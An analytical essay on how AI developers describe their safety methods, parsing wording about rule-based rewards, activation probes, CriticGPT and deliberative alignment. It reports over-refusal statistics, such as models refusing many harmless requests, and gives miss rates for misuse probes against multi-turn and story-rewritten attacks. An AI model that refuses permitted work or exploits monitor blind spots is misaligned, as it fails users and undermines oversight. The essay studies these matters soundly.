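Google says it borrowed the technique of having a language model revise answers and choose between several candidates using "constitutions", which in this case were variants of Google's own content policies. It combined the results with examples collected from people and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Google used different constitutions for different kinds of harmful request. On controversial subjects such as elections, for example, it encouraged the model to take a neutral point of view.

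Google therefore kept the idea of written principles but replaced their content. It kept the revisions but doesn't mention critiques. For the second stage, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Constitutional AI partly replaces. Bai and colleagues' results depended on the parts that Google changed or didn't mention. They found that writing a critique first made answers less harmful than revising directly, and that reinforcement learning with AI feedback brought significant further gains. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well Google's method worked.

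Even so, Google's account is more useful than many stronger claims. Google explains what the constitutions contained, what the language model did with them, and at which stage the data entered training. The phrase "a version of Constitutional AI" would have sounded like a bigger commitment, but without the explanation it would have told readers none of this. Google doesn't say how much of the data came from the recipe or how much the recipe improved the models.

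### Adaptation as ordinary engineering

Developers can reasonably reply that adapting a method is ordinary engineering and often improves it. For example, the original Constitutional Classifiers system refused 44% of requests, so no company could have sold a model that used it. The researchers' changes removed most of the refusals, and the later guards also did better on replayed attacks.

The inventors of a method may even recommend changing it. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. They thought a wider group of people should develop better ones, suited to where a model would be used. By that standard, Google was right to substitute its own policies.

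This defense is a good answer to the suspicion that "a version of" means a weakened copy. But it gives only a general reason to expect sensible changes, and engineers who adapt a method usually have several conflicting aims. A smaller classifier costs less to run but may miss more attacks. A guard can improve on the measure its developer cared about most and get worse on another.

To show that an adaptation worked, a developer has to test the adapted system, preferably on the same measures as the original. Anthropic did this for robustness when it ran the old and new guards against the same attacks. A similar comparison for false positives would need only both guards' refusal rates on the same sample of ordinary conversations, and would let customers judge how often the Opus 4 guards were likely to interrupt them.

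## "Part of our safety stack": how large a part the method played

Phrases such as "part of", "a key component of" and "one of several layers" place a method among other safeguards without specifying how much it contributed. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether the method accounted for most of a released model's safety or almost none of it.

Two of these phrases appear in OpenAI's July 2024 post *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Rule-based rewards (RBRs) are reinforcement learning scores based on how well an answer follows written rules. OpenAI calls them "a key component" of its safety stack, the full set of safeguards it applies to its models. Later in the same paragraph, it says it has used RBRs "as part of our safety stack since" the launch of GPT-4, "including GPT-4o mini", and plans to use them in future models.

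### Reading the sentence word by word

"Have used" means that OpenAI applied the method at least once. Together with "since", it suggests regular use, as in "I have cycled to work since March." But someone who took the bus on rainy days could truthfully say that too. OpenAI's statement could likewise be true even if the company left the method out of some models it released in the 16 months between GPT-4's launch and the post.

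It is unclear exactly what "RBRs" refers to. OpenAI's post calls the method "new" but dates its use to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Both statements can be true if the name also covers an earlier form of the method.

"Part of" sets no minimum. A sprinkler system and a no-smoking sign are both part of a building's fire safety.

A "safety stack" covers several stages. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model's own resistance to jailbreaks as one layer of the stack and mentions classifiers as additional safeguards. So the phrase alone doesn't establish that OpenAI used the rewards in training. The method's inventors also used its rules to check machine-written example answers and to grade finished models, and either use could count as part of a safety stack. Here, the surrounding text confirms that OpenAI used the rewards in training, because it describes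 using them in reinforcement learning.

"Including GPT-4o mini" identifies one model and suggests that there were others, but doesn't identify them. The sentence doesn't mention GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. On the narrowest reading, it covers GPT-4o mini and perhaps GPT-4 itself.

"Key component" is stronger than "part of" but no more specific. Readers learn that OpenAI considers the method important, but they get nothing they could check. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* is more useful. It calls rule-based reward models "one of our main tools" for steering GPT-4 toward appropriate refusals. This still doesn't quantify the method's contribution, but it does limit the claim to refusals. OpenAI describes different methods for other problems, such as made-up facts.

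Others stated the claim more firmly when they repeated it. *Rule-Based Rewards*, The Decoder's news report on the post, advertises insight into "the GPT-4 safety stack" in its headline and then explains the 2024 method. The system card shows that the 2023 method was different, but a reader of the article would assume that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the 2024 method.

### Two methods under one name

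To train GPT-4, OpenAI used a second copy of GPT-4 as a classifier. The classifier received an answer, usually with the user's prompt, and a multiple-choice rubric written by people. The options in one rubric ran from A to R and included a plain refusal, a refusal that gives reasons, and several kinds of harmful content. OpenAI turned the classifier's choice into additional reward during reinforcement learning, but only on a subset of the training prompts. On those prompts, it rewarded refusals of requests it knew to be harmful and answers to requests it knew to be safe.

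*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the July post, splits the rubric into many small yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The researchers say language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

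The total reward for an answer is then

R_tot = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model. Each φ is a number describing the answer, such as the probability that it contains an apology, and each w is the weight given to that number. For requests that the model should firmly refuse, Mu and colleagues used 20 such numbers, 15 for individual propositions and five for broader classes such as "ideal".

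Both methods rely on rules written by people and a language model that applies them. Both add the result to the reward from an ordinary reward model, and in both cases OpenAI also trained the model to imitate machine-written examples of good refusals. They differ in several details:

| | GPT-4 (2023) | Research paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4, given instructions but no worked examples | A model fine-tuned only to be helpful, given a few worked examples |
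| Form of the rules | Multiple-choice rubric | Separate yes-or-no propositions |
| Ordinary reward model | Trained on human rankings, some of which OpenAI rewrote to remove conflicts | Trained on rankings of helpfulness alone |
| Weights | "Optimal" weights, with no published procedure | Fitted by a published procedure |

The two forms differ partly in degree. The published GPT-4 rubric has three yes-or-no questions before the multiple-choice options, so it already contained the idea of propositions, and OpenAI can reasonably use one name for both forms. But we can't tell from the July sentence which form OpenAI used for GPT-4o mini, or whether it used something in between.

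### How a method can be in use and do nothing

The formula shows why readers can learn so little about a method's effect from the word "used". Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house, and the model produces two answers, one that gives instructions and one that refuses in a slightly preachy tone. The ordinary reward model scores only helpfulness, so it gives the instructions 2.0 points and the refusal 0.5. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

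The developer adds three propositions:

| Proposition | Weight | Probability for the instructions | Probability for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | −2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| States that it can't comply | +1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Is judgmental | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For the instructions, the rules add −1.8 + 0.1 + 0 = −1.7, bringing the total down to 0.3. For the refusal, they add 0 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, bringing its total up to 1.3. The refusal now scores higher, so training will push the model toward refusing.

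Now the developer keeps the same rules and grader but shrinks all the weights:

| Weights | Instructions | Refusal | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.30 | 1.30 | Refusal |
| Half | 1.15 | 0.90 | Instructions |
| One-thousandth | 1.998 | 0.501 | Instructions |

The harmful answer ranks first again once the weights fall below 60% of their original size. At half size the rules still have some influence, because reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward as well as to the ranking, and the harmful answer's lead has shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.25. At one-thousandth of their original size, the rules have practically no influence. The grader still scores every answer and the developer still pays for it, so "We used rule-based rewards" is true in every row.

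OpenAI almost certainly didn't use tiny weights with GPT-4. The system card says it computed weights to "overcome undesired preferences" of the ordinary reward model, which tiny ones could not do. The procedure in the 2024 paper also discourages tiny weights. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on sets of four machine-written answers per prompt, penalizing any weights that failed to put the better answer of a pair at least one point ahead. The full weights in the example just meet that standard. A reader learns all this from the technical descriptions, since the phrase "part of our safety stack" is consistent with any row of the table.

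Mu and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the example. They trained a model with weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with disallowed content. When the model should have firmly refused, it did so in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. A second model, trained with the same weights multiplied by ten, did so 67.5% of the time, but the two models scored about the same on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness. The strength of the rewards greatly affected how the model refused but had very little effect on whether it made the right choice.

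### What the 2024 results measured

The main experiment compared three versions of a large experimental model. The researchers trained a baseline only to be helpful, with no safety data. They trained a second version with safety data from human annotators, and a third with rule-based rewards. For the third, they labeled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

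Members of the research team then judged the models' answers without seeing which model had written them. The researchers combined two percentages into an F1 score, which is high only when both percentages are high:

| Model | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only baseline | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
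| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The paper's abstract highlights an F1 of 97.1 for rule-based rewards against 91.7 for the model trained on human safety data. That gap comes entirely from refusals of harmless requests, shown in the middle column of percentages. The model trained on human safety data produced nothing disallowed in this test but refused about 15% of harmless requests, so its F1 was lower than that of the helpful-only baseline, which had no safety data. Rule-based rewards scored 1.3 points above that baseline. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, so chance could explain the difference.

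The difference was clearer on a harder test, which used 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The helpful-only model avoided disallowed content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the model with rule-based rewards and 99.8% for the model trained on human safety data. Together, the results are good evidence that the method makes a model much safer without making it refuse many harmless requests.

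The scores come from experimental models, not GPT-4o mini. The largest of these models were about the size of GPT-4 but used what the researchers call a "greatly reduced data mix". The content policy covered four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), and the researchers say it does not reflect any real policy. GPT-4o mini is also a small model, and the scores changed with size. In automated tests of a much smaller experimental model, the two comparison models ranked in the same order, but the lead of rule-based rewards over the helpful-only baseline grew to about four points.

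OpenAI blurs this difference in the July post, where it says its research shows that the rewards "significantly enhance the safety of our AI systems". Readers will probably take "our AI systems" to mean ChatGPT and similar products. In reporting the results, OpenAI uses more specific wording and attributes them to models trained "in our experiments".

The GPT-4 system card does report measurements on a released model. OpenAI says GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But OpenAI credits a combination of measures, and GPT-4 was also a new and more capable model, so no one can tell from that figure how much the rule-based reward model contributed.

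### Looking for the method in later models

Readers can check OpenAI's plan to implement the method in future models against later documents. The first to appear after the post are compatible with the plan but don't confirm it. OpenAI says in the introduction to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published the following month, that it built on the mitigations it had developed for GPT-4. Rule-based rewards were among those. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes combining new supervision techniques with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, "similar to those used for GPT-4o". That description could include rule-based rewards, since OpenAI adds them to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

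OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another method, which teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The company says it used this method to align its o-series reasoning models. A developer could use both methods on the same model, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI had dropped rule-based rewards.

The evidence is stronger for GPT-5. In that model's system card, OpenAI names safe-completions as its "latest approach to safety training". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models, one scoring an answer's safety and the other its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The final reward is the product of the two scores. An answer with a safety score of zero therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, whereas in the 2024 formula a very helpful answer could make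 up for a safety penalty if the weights were small.

Yuan and colleagues mention rule-based rewards only as related work, and contrast their own reward with methods that treat safety as a separate task. Three of them had also worked on the 2024 paper, so they knew the earlier method well. OpenAI probably did not use the 2024 formula as the main safety reward for GPT-5. Whether OpenAI abandoned rule-based rewards depends on how broadly one defines the term, since the newer safety score also comes from a model that compares answers with a written policy.

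By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the official description of training had shrunk to a three-paragraph section of the system card on data and training. OpenAI doesn't mention rule-based rewards there, but it doesn't describe any other reward either.

The method's absence from later system cards is weak evidence that OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI had already declined to detail its training method in the GPT-4 report, and a company with that policy will often leave a method out of a system card whether or not it used it. But in the system card accompanying that report, OpenAI described the rule-based reward model and printed part of a rubric, so the later omissions count for a little more than they would if it had never disclosed such things.

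A search can also miss documents, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards and addenda for many smaller releases, including specialized models and monthly updates. Someone who checks only the cards for the best-known models can report that those cards don't name the method, but can't conclude that OpenAI never mentioned it again.

### Why one layer's share is hard to state

OpenAI could defend "part of our safety stack" by arguing that no single number describes a layer's share. Suppose a model without safeguards would give users 100 harmful answers. Training stops 90% of them, and a separate classifier stops 90% of those that reach it. With training alone, 10 harmful answers would reach users, and with both safeguards, 1 would. The classifier therefore stops 9 answers if the developer adds it after training, but 90 if the developer adds it first. It is equally good in both cases,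 and "one of several layers" describes it fairly.

The same thing happens within training. Mu and colleagues tested their smaller model with and without two ingredients of their method, the rule-based reward and the machine-written example answers:

| Training | F1 | Firm refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only baseline | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| Example answers, no rule-based reward | 92.3 | 0.0% |
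| Rule-based reward, no example answers | 92.2 | 61.7% |
| Both | 94.1 | 76.7% |

Adding the rule-based reward raised F1 by 2.3 points without the example answers and by 1.8 points with them. These differences are at most about twice their standard errors, and the comparison with the baseline is slightly unfair because the baseline also saw no safety prompts during reinforcement learning. The effect on style is clear, since the model never refused in the ideal style without the rule-based reward.

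So the method's share depends on the order in which you count the ingredients and on what you measure. The amount of training a method takes up doesn't show its share either. In an early run by Mu and colleagues, safety examples made up 1% of the reward model's data, yet they taught a model to refuse every harmless request in the test. An author therefore has good reason to write "part of" rather than give a misleading percentage.

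### What an ablation could report

Even if the method's share is hard to give, a developer can still report what happens when it removes the method, as in the table above for an experimental model. A developer could do the same for a released model by repeating the reinforcement learning without the rule-based reward and keeping everything else the same. This would take far less compute than building a second model from scratch, because the developer wouldn't need to repeat pretraining.

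Yuan and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of safe-completions in a released model. They trained two models using a setup similar to that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's released models. The only intended difference was that one received the older refusal training and the other received safe-completion training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but those differ in many other ways.

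On openly malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers about 10 percentage points more often than o3, but in the controlled pair, safety stayed about the same. The controlled test suggests that much of the 10-point gain came from changes other than the new training, although the researchers think stronger models may also learn more from the method. On ambiguous prompts, safety improved in both comparisons, so the evidence for the method is much stronger there.

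OpenAI also estimates how often a model's outputs would comply with its policies without the rest of the safety stack. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the estimate for the harassment policy is 99.9534%. This estimate covers the model's own behavior, but only an ablation can separate the effect of one training method from another's.

OpenAI could have reported the method's effect on GPT-4o mini in one sentence, which would have been more informative than the word "key". With invented numbers, it might read, "Without rule-based rewards, the model answered 6% of harmful test requests instead of 2%, and refused 3% of harmless ones instead of 4%." Readers would also need to know the margin of error and whether any safeguards outside the model were running. Secrecy is a weak reason to omit such a sentence, because it would reveal neither the rules nor the weights. In the July post, OpenAI said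 it planned more extensive ablations of the method's components.

### Restating the claim

A version of OpenAI's sentence that stays within the evidence would be longer:

OpenAI used a rule-based reward model in training GPT-4 and called it one of its main tools for getting the model to refuse appropriately. In July 2024, it said it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch and named GPT-4o mini as an example. It didn't specify which form of the method it used or how heavily it weighted the rewards. In experiments on research models, the 2024 form of the method made answers safer while causing few unnecessary refusals, but those experiments don't show how much the method contributed to GPT-4, GPT-4o mini or any other released model. OpenAI also said it planned to use the method in later models, but by 2025 it was describing a different safety reward for GPT-5.

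## "Informed" and "plan to": whether the method itself reached users

OpenAI wrote that it had used rule-based rewards. Developers sometimes make the weaker claim that research "informed" a product, which means that the people who built the product took the research into account in some decision. The company may have shipped the paper's design, shipped a different one that the paper made look better, or only learned which designs to avoid.

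Research can also "inform" a decision without changing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that findings from outside testers "informed the CCL determination." A CCL, or critical capability level, is a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The outside findings were consistent with Google's own, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the thresholds. Google would probably have concluded the same without the outside findings, but "informed" is still fair because they provided a second opinion.

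"Contributed to" is a little stronger, because it claims a share in the result. It leaves open how large the share was.

### Probes for Gemini

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper on activation probes for Gemini, Google's family of models. They write in the abstract that their work "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes" in versions of Gemini that people use. Elsewhere they write "directly informed" and specify that the probes detect cyberattacks. "Directly" rules out an indirect influence, but Google could still have deployed a design that isn't in the paper.

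The title calls the probes "production-ready", which describes their quality, not whether they were used. The experiments are also narrower than the deployment claim. The main ones test probes for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. In an appendix, the researchers tried their designs on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, but on tasks unrelated to misuse, such as sorting news stories by topic. Their misuse probes read only what the user sends, whereas the probe in Anthropic's two-stage guard also scores Claude's answer.

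The work mainly addressed the problem of long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can hide a short harmful request in a lot of ordinary code. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score 0, the average is 0.001, almost the same as a harmless prompt's score.

The researchers compared several ways around this:

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed in long prompts |
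|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | Averages the scores of all tokens | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | Averages them, but gives some tokens more weight | 87.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | The same, with long prompts in its training data | 1.3% |
| Rolling probe | Averages over short stretches and takes the highest result | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | Uses a design that an automated search found | 4.8% |

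They chose the rolling probe for further experiments. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The most accurate cascade sent about 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash by one figure in the paper and about 3% by another. It worked better than sending every query to Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

### Which design Google deployed

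The researchers don't say which design was deployed in the abstract, the results, the conclusion or the acknowledgments. Google may have used the rolling probe or the attention probe trained on long prompts. The latter was about as accurate but cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short prompts. For a product that handles only short prompts, Google could have used the plain attention probe, which the researchers think may be the best choice when real prompts resemble the training data. In that case, the paper's main contribution would have been to warn where that probe shouldn't be used.

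The researchers found that no probe in the paper was clearly best, and they say that wide error bars make it difficult to recommend a single design. Readers therefore can't assume that Google simply took the best one.

In the acknowledgments, which are more revealing than the abstract, the researchers thank a group at Google called Gemini Introspection for "adding probes to production Gemini deployments which we collaborated on." So another team had a leading part in putting probes into the product, and the researchers helped. "Informed" looks like an honest hedge, and perhaps an understatement, since the researchers could reasonably say they contributed to the deployment. Google also has a security reason not to name the design it deployed, since the paper reports how often each probe misses each kind of attack.

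The sentence in the abstract establishes that by January 2026, Google had put probes for preventing misuse into at least one version of Gemini that the public or customers could use. Many claims of use are less definite about whether anything shipped. But the sentence doesn't identify the models or explain what happens when a probe flags a prompt. Google might block the answer, send the prompt to a second classifier or alert a reviewer. "Deployment" could also cover a shadow deployment, in which probes run without affecting responses, though "mitigation" suggests that Google acts on the flags.

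### What "successful" could mean

The researchers call the deployment "successful" without giving a measurement. The word could mean that the probes catch attacks, rarely bother ordinary users, or take little compute. It could also mean only that the launch went smoothly.

Their experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. To set the score at which each probe would flag a prompt, they minimized a weighted total of its errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Earlier in the project they had counted it 50 times as heavily, but they changed this because the probes were missing too many attacks. The rolling probe did very differently under the two settings:

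| Error | False alarms weighted 50 to 1 | False alarms weighted 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, direct attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

A product manager worried about complaints might call the first setting more successful, while a security team would probably choose the second. The researchers write that "we are a long way from adversarial robustness in this domain."

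Success also depends on what happens after the probe flags a prompt. Suppose that 100 of every million short prompts are real attacks (an invented figure) and that all of them are direct. At the second setting, the rolling probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. That could be acceptable if a flag only sends the prompt to a language model for a second check, but it would annoy many users if every flag blocked an answer.

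### Checking the claim against model cards

Google DeepMind says it publishes its full evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, so these are the natural places to look for mention of the probes.

The Gemini 3 Pro report came out two months before the probes paper. In it, Google DeepMind writes that safeguards "may include query filters", fine-tuning and input filtering. This wording doesn't commit the company to any of them, and a probe that reads prompts could count as a query filter. Google is more specific about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It lists several defenses, including content classifiers and the removal of suspicious links.

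The model cards published after the paper don't establish whether the method itself reached users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, doesn't mention probes and refers readers to the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, for risks and mitigations. The July card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), refers readers to the same February card but also mentions that the company has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety." Unless Google updated the February card, it can't describe safeguards added after February.

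Also in July, Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quoted Tulsee Doshi, a product director at Google, on another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Doshi said it had enhanced safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, which made it "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks." Doshi named no method in the quoted statement, so readers of the probes paper can't tell from it whether the safeguards were probes. A new text classifier or better refusal training would fit the description equally well.

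For newer models, the first place to look is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on safeguards that operate while the model is running and on how well the safeguards against cyber misuse resist attack. If the report named a probe design and gave its results, that would be much stronger evidence than the January abstract. If it didn't mention the method, that would be only weak evidence that Google isn't using it, as with OpenAI's system cards.

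A restatement of the January claim could read:

By January 2026, Google had deployed activation probes against misuse in at least one user-facing version of Gemini. Google DeepMind researchers who collaborated on this work said their findings had informed the deployment. They did not say which probe design Google used or how they judged the deployment successful.

### CriticGPT and statements about the future

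Other sentences connect research to products that don't use it yet. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI built it to help the people who compare ChatGPT's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train it, OpenAI asked people to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them as if they had just found them. The same people then judged which of several machine-written critiques had caught the bug.

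Near the start of the post, OpenAI writes that it is "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline." At the end, it says it is "planning to scale this work further and put it into practice." The statements are compatible, but the second makes it clearer that OpenAI had not yet put the research into practice.

OpenAI commits to little in the first sentence. "Beginning the work" would be true if a few engineers had started designing the software. "CriticGPT-like" could describe a different model, and OpenAI had good reason to allow for one, because it had trained CriticGPT on fairly short answers and said that longer, more complex tasks would need new methods.

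Even if fully integrated, CriticGPT would have reached users only indirectly. It would have helped people compare answers, those comparisons would have trained a reward model, and the reward model would have helped train ChatGPT. Any improvement in the comparisons could have shrunk by the time it reached ChatGPT. OpenAI found that people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they performed equally well. This result measures the reviewers' work, not the quality of a model trained on it.

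News outlets both weakened and strengthened the claim. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that OpenAI "plans to integrate CriticGPT", which uses a weaker verb but replaces "CriticGPT-like models" with CriticGPT itself. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT to Review GPT-4’s Performance* more strongly described CriticGPT as "in the process of being integrated". On the same page, in a list of takeaways it labels as drafted with AI, the magazine also changed the 60% win rate to a 60% improvement in "review efficiency".

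The June 2024 post can't show whether OpenAI finished the work. To find out, a reader would need a later statement in the past tense, preferably one that names a released model and explains how trainers used the critiques.

### What would make each phrase false

One way to compare such phrases is to ask what would have to be the case for each to be false. From the hardest to falsify to the easiest, they are:

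| Wording | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "We are exploring" | Nobody at the company was looking into the idea |
| "We plan to" | The company had no such intention when it wrote the sentence |
| "We are beginning to" | No work had started |
| "We have deployed" | The method was not running in any product |

A company's claim to be "exploring" a method is almost impossible to disprove, because one employee reading about it could count. A statement that the company plans to use a method requires a real intention, but it doesn't become false if the company later changes its mind. OpenAI's July 2024 plan to keep using rule-based rewards could have been sincere, even though the company was describing a different safety reward by the time of GPT-5.

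"Beginning to" is a stronger claim than "plan to" because it requires some work to exist already. The difference is small in practice, since outsiders can rarely verify either an intention or work that has just started. A deadline would matter more. If a developer said it would add a specific guard to a specific model by March, readers could check in April, and the company would have to explain why it had missed the date if it had.

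"Have deployed" is the only one of the four that requires a working system, and outsiders can sometimes find evidence of one, for example by testing whether a guard blocks certain requests. "Informed" has no fixed place in this ranking because its strength depends on the words that follow. "Informed our thinking" is about as hard to disprove as "exploring." "Informed the deployment of probes" combines the claim that Google deployed probes, which can plainly be false, with a claim about why it built them as it did, which is much harder to disprove.

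## "Used in training": at what stage, how much and to what effect

Readers depend almost entirely on the developer's account of how a safety method was used in training, and developers often write only that they "used" it. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a guard is running by sending it requests that it should block, but a training method is applied before the model's release, and users can't switch it off to see what changes.

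### What the phrase allows

"Used in training" is literally true if the method played any part at any stage. A method can supply examples for the model to learn from, score answers or remove data, though most readers will picture the first. In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) says it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, which detects harmful text, to keep explicit and other harmful material out of the training data. OpenAI could truthfully say it used the Moderation API in training o1, even though the tool only removed material.

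A filter can also choose between example answers. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues generated conversations in which an AI system is tempted to misbehave, and had a language model discard those in which the system did. This did not work very well, and filtering with the model that scored Claude's answers in reinforcement learning worked even less well. They think that model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations.

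Some material is used to produce the training data but is not included in it. Kutasov and colleagues improved their example answers by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model was not trained on them, but they could still say that they had used the instructions in training.

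"Used in training" can describe a method that the developer used on only some models in a family. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of its blackmail test, but not Opus 4.5. A statement that Anthropic used such data "in training Claude 4.5" would be accurate for only two of the three models.

Other common wordings differ a little. "Trained on" is the most definite because it usually refers to the data itself, while "trained with" also covers filters and graders. "Helped align" adds a claim that the method made an improvement, however small. "Used to align" can describe either what the developer intended or what it achieved.

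### Why the stage matters

The same material can have different effects at different stages. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They wrote documents about the constitution, then converted each one into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. They trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

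The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than those trained on chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that it may learn from the chats only that the assistant tends to invent answers about itself. The statement "We trained Claude on its constitution" would be true whether the training used documents or chats.

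Developers may also find that one training stage matters more than others for their own models. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* calls supervised fine-tuning "a high leverage place to intervene" for Gemini's safety and behavior. The researchers say they plan to try intervening there, so the paper suggests where a method might work well but does not claim that one was used.

The effect of a method used early also has to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. They trained three on documents about the constitution, and two of those also on better example answers. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that had behaved better before it still behaved better afterwards.

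This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning in the experiment used only tasks about avoiding harm. Developers also train released models on a large and growing set of tasks meant to improve their capabilities, which could weaken the effects of the earlier training. A developer that names an early stage should therefore say whether it measured the effect on the finished model.

### How a small share can matter

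A method that made up a small share of the training can still have a large effect. Mu and colleagues compared their rule-based rewards with human safety data, which made up only about 3% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning and 1% of the reward model's data. The model trained on the human safety data complied with 84.7% of harmless requests, against 98.1% for the model without safety data, so it refused about eight times as many.

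The researchers got this result only after fixing the data, which at first had made the model refuse every harmless request. They traced the problem to the ranked answers used to train the reward model. Too few of the low-ranked answers to harmless requests were refusals, so the reward model had little basis for scoring refusals low.

The 1% share is misleading. The other 99% contained no requests for unsafe content, so the small set was the reward model's only guidance on such requests. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the model did only slightly worse on both safety and unnecessary refusals.

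The drop from 98.1% to 84.7% doesn't isolate the effect of the human safety data, because the model trained on that data was apparently also trained on potentially unsafe requests during reinforcement learning, while the comparison model wasn't. But the model trained with rule-based rewards also saw those requests during reinforcement learning, and it complied with 97.0% of harmless requests, so training on them probably doesn't explain the refusals by itself.

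The size of the side effect also depended on the test. Mu and colleagues tried 198 harmless prompts from a public collection, each designed to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The model trained on human safety data complied with 95.5% of them, and the model trained without safety data complied with 99.5%. A developer that reported only this test would make the side effect look minor.

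Models can also become safer without any safety data. Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone made their model's answers safer than after fine-tuning. They suspect this training encouraged politeness, which tends to go with safety. A developer that compares a model before and after training could therefore credit a safety method with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

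### What OpenAI says about deliberative alignment

In its December 2024 post on deliberative alignment, OpenAI writes, "We used deliberative alignment to align OpenAI's o-series models." This is a fairly strong claim because it names the method, says it was already used, and identifies a family of released models. However, OpenAI doesn't say "all" o-series models, and the results in the post are for o1.

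The rest of the post answers the question about the stage. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful. It then builds a set of examples:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy.
2. The model reasons about the policy in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and then answers.
3. A reward model that can read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
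4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt but leaves the reasoning and the answer.

OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these examples, which teaches it to recall the policy without being shown it. It then uses the reward model that filtered the examples to score answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it used or how much of the reinforcement learning was about safety.

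OpenAI's other documents vary in how clearly they name the method. In the introduction to the o1 system card PDF, OpenAI says its models "can reason about our safety policies in context", which describes an ability but not how the models acquired it. On the card's web page, OpenAI (2024) adds the method's name to that sentence, so someone who read only the PDF's introduction could miss the claim that the method was used. A footnote in the *o3-mini system card* defines deliberative alignment as a training approach and links to the post.

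The o1 card also reports results for the released model. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the earlier GPT-4o. On an easier set, GPT-4o had already reached 99%, so o1 had almost no room to improve. On requests that included images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but it avoided unsafe answers slightly less often (96%, compared with 99%).

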